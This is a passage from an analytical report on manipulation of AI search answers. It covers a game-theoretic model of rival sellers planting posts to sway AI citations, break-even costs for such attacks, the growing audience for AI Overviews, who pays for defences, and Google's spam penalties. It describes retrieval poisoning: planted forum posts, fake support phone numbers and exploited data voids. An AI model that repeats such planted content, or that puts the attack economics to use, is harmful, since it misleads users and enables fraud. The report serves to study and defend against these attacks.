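|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation, cost paid every round | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Retaliation in one round only | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Permanent retaliation, cost paid once | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

With a single retaliation, the threshold is 1 − 2c/p, which falls as p falls, so a partial defence always helps. With a one-time cost, even a defence that cuts success to 5% leaves the truce fragile, because a seller who has already paid for the software can keep attacking for free. Defenders should therefore prefer measures that make attackers pay repeatedly, such as deleting planted posts, which the attacker then has to replace.

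Hu also warns that a defence that only caps the success rate of attacks may have no effect. Suppose stronger attacks cost more, with c = 0.1p², and δ and β are both 0.8. The most profitable success rate is then about 28%, so a 40% cap would not reduce attackers' profit. A cap below 28% would reduce it, but no cap above zero would make holding back the better choice, because very weak attacks cost almost nothing.

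This result depends on both sellers having the same success rate, so that a seller who builds a stronger attack also faces a stronger one. That could happen if rivals copy whatever works. But if the rival's success rate stayed the same, Hu's formulas for unequal sellers imply that the attacker in this example should use the strongest attack available, and any cap would reduce its profit. The warning is more convincing where strong attacks are very expensive. If raising success from 30% to 90% costs more than the extra sales are worth, ruling out rates above 70% removes only options nobody would use.

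### Which attackers the model fits

The model best fits established companies that compete for the same customers, such as camera makers or the hotels in one town. They expect to stay in business, and each has something to lose if the others retaliate.

Even for them, the thresholds are hard to compare with how patient real companies are. If a round lasts a month and a company discounts profits by 20% a year, its δ is about 0.985. That is above every threshold in the two tables, so the model would predict truces almost everywhere. But a company that might leave the market gives future profits less weight, and a 15% chance each month of dropping the product would lower its δ to about 0.84.

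Real sellers also differ, and Hu shows that the truce depends on the one with the most to gain from breaking it. That seller may have cheaper attacks, a higher success rate or less patience. One company close to bankruptcy could be enough to end the truce.

Hu extends the model to larger markets and concludes that holding back becomes easier when many sellers attack, because they share the gains. This conclusion is doubtful because the formula gives every attacker a share of the market whenever any attack succeeds, even if its own failed. The formula also doesn't match the main model's payoffs for two sellers. With the formula corrected, the threshold at a 25% success rate is about 0.96 for ten sellers, compared with 0.88 for two. The temptation to attack is greater with ten sellers because one who attacks alone and succeeds takes the customers of nine rivals instead of one.

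The least realistic assumption is that sellers can see each other's attacks. In practice, a company sees only that an AI system has stopped recommending it. AI answers vary so much between identical requests that this could easily be chance, and a rival's better page could have the same effect as a dishonest one. Sellers therefore can't reliably detect and punish a rival that breaks the truce. Hu acknowledges this problem and describes the assumption as the best case for restraint.

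The model doesn't fit fraudsters or states. A scammer who plants a false airline phone number doesn't share a market with the airline, and the airline won't retaliate by planting numbers of its own. A government that spreads propaganda may have rivals who do the same, but it doesn't give up half of a market by starting. The simpler comparison of B with C suits these attackers better. The paradox also disappears, because a lower success rate reduces their benefit and there is no truce to disturb.

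### The audience grows and the price of a post does not

AI answers already have a large audience. In October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users and that Google search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

Many people also see AI answers in Google's AI Overviews, summaries that usually appear above the ordinary search results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found an overview on about 18% of their Google searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found one on about 42% of searches in January and February 2026. The second study recruited active Chrome users from a survey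 site, so the real increase may have been smaller.

Overviews draw on web pages by design, but chatbots don't search for every question. Liu and colleagues list a "trigger" rate for each of the ten platforms they tested, apparently the share of 120 test questions that led to a web search. It ranged from 80.8% for Google AI to 100% for Grok and Perplexity. They chose questions that need outside evidence, so rates in everyday use are probably lower.

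In the 2025 data, Chapekis and colleagues found that only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on a cited source. The true figure could be slightly higher because the team recorded at most three sources per overview. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

Those figures don't prove that overviews reduce clicks, because overviews may appear on questions that need less reading. Agarwal and Sen tested the effect with a browser extension that hid overviews from a random group of users. On searches where Google would have shown an overview, people made 0.61 clicks to outside sites per search if the extension hid it and 0.38 if it didn't. They made no such clicks on 54% of these searches when the overview was hidden and 72% when it was shown. In a later article, they report that links inside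 overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

People say they are more careful than this. A survey covered by Press Gazette found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The gap is large enough to suggest that many overestimate how often they check, though news readers may also check more often than people who search for other things.

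Fewer clicks have mixed effects for attackers. A seller who needs people to visit a shop loses some of them, but a fraudster whose false phone number appears in the answer doesn't. Both benefit when nobody opens the cited page and notices that a new account posted it last week.

The larger audience is a clearer advantage. The boot seller who uses a cheap vendor faces a total cost of $111, including the expected penalty. Suppose the posts change 1% of answers, roughly the rate at which planted details about a real debate got into answers on the live web. With the earlier figures of $2 per changed answer and 30 days of effect, the seller breaks even at 185 AI answers a day. If 18% of Google searches produce an overview, the subject needs about 1,030 searches a day to reach that number. At 42%, it needs only 440, so many more subjects are popular enough to be worth attacking at the same cost.

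In Hu's model, c is the cost of an attack as a share of the market's profit, so a larger audience lowers it. If the market grows tenfold and the attack costs the same, c falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The threshold then rises from 0.88 to 0.94 at a 25% success rate, and from 0.59 to 0.95 at a 5% success rate. A defence that cuts the success rate to 5% therefore no longer makes the truce fairly secure. A market that is still growing also gives patient sellers more future profit to protect, which partly offsets this effect.

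Cheaper text generation lowers c too. Hu based the range for c on the experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues, in which using the models cost about $15, $50 or $450, depending on the provider. A tenfold fall in those prices would have the same effect on the threshold as a tenfold larger market. Further savings hardly matter to a seller with one product, because writing is already so cheap. They matter more to someone who tailors text to each of thousands of questions, or who rewrites every post so that sites can't recognise duplicates.

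### Who pays for the defence

A website can delete a planted post, an AI company can decline to cite it, and a reader can check it before believing the answer. If none of them acts, the reader bears most of the loss, so the website and the AI company have less incentive to spend money on prevention.

Liu and colleagues call part of this problem the "citation–governance gap". An AI company decides which sites its system cites, but not who can post on them. It can't moderate Reddit or Sohu, and those sites' moderators can't see which posts an AI system is about to repeat to thousands of people.

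The website pays for moderation, and AI answers can reduce the traffic that funds it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites data from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing that in mid-2025 Google's crawler collected about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a website. Wikipedia is an extreme case because volunteers remove false edits without pay. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes that Wikipedia is among the sources AI summaries cite most often. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and the same paper cites research in which AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit. A site with such an agreement has a stronger reason to keep its text clean because it can sell access to that text.

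Google can better afford to pay. Its revenue from search and related services rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua. Agarwal and Sen detected no change in ad clicks when overviews appeared, although their estimate was imprecise. An AI company can also check a page once for everyone who would read the answer. If 1,000 people each spend a minute checking the same false claim, they spend nearly 17 hours in total.

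One defence would be to show fewer overviews. In the experiment, people whose overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily. This suggests that Google could withhold an overview when it finds only one or two weak sources, with little harm to users. The idea still needs a direct test, because the researchers hid every overview and did not look at data voids separately. The result also suggests that Google may feel little pressure to improve its overviews, because if users don't notice when overviews disappear, many may not notice when one is wrong.

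Readers seem to know that the answers can be unreliable. In the survey reported by Press Gazette, only a fifth of people trust answers from AI chatbots, and in the UK only 6% do. But this distrust doesn't help readers much if they don't open the source.

Some proposals to help publishers could make manipulation easier. Britain's competition authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google can use their content in overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring back much traffic, because the overview would still appear and draw on other sites. They also warn that answers may get worse if many good publishers withdraw. An attacker would then face less competition, and some well-covered subjects could become data voids.

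### Rules and penalties

Google's own rules apply most directly to this kind of manipulation. In March 2024, it introduced a policy against buying expired domains and filling them with low-value content to manipulate search rankings (Google, 2024). On 15 May 2026, it clarified that all its spam policies also cover AI answers in Search, and its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses. PPC Land (2026) notes that the clarification applied existing rules and did not create new ones.

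Google's policies cover most of the retrieval methods that researchers have tested or observed. They prohibit hidden text, mass-produced pages, spam in comments and forums, and false contact details for customer support. Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results, and it notifies the owner when a human reviewer imposes the penalty.

These penalties deter some attackers much more than others. A company that depends on its website could lose a lot of business if Google demoted it, while someone who used a $12 domain would lose only the $12. If the planted text is a comment on another person's site, any demotion affects that site. Its owner therefore has a reason to moderate comments, but the attacker loses little more than the post.

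Hu's model gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed to deter attacks. Once c reaches half of p, attacking first doesn't pay even for a seller who cares only about the current round. At a 25% success rate, that is 12.5% of the market's profit, or $175 in the $1,400 market. If the posts cost $14, the expected penalty has to be at least $161. A 10% chance of losing $1,610 would be enough, as would a 1% chance of losing $16,100, but a disposable account is worth far less than either amount.

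Penalties also affect more than the cost of an attack. Hu suggests that demoting every page involved in a manipulation contest would reduce what sellers earn when both attack, and that permanent records of misconduct would lead sellers to give more weight to future profits. Combining these measures with better detection should reduce the risk that a partial defence backfires.

Google's rules have gaps, however. They govern Google Search, so they can't stop ChatGPT or Doubao from citing a page that Google has removed. The policy on sites that lend their reputation to other people's content exempts press-release services and sites designed for user posts, although the separate ban on user-generated spam still applies to them. The policy is also weaker for users in the European Economic Area, where Google may only rank the pages separately from the rest of the site, so that they no longer benefit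 from its reputation. Elsewhere, Google can penalise the pages directly.

Ordinary law can impose much larger losses. Taking money while posing as an airline's support line is fraud no matter how the victim found the number, and a company that plants false praise for its own products may break consumer protection law. But authorities first have to find out who paid for the post.

There is little public evidence of enforcement. Google finished rolling out a spam update in June 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable, but its policy page doesn't include how often it has punished anyone for manipulating AI answers, so nobody outside the company can estimate the chance of getting caught. Competition authorities have been more visible. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have both targeted AI Overviews.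 Britain's proposed remedy deals with publishers' control over their content, so it wouldn't raise an attacker's costs.
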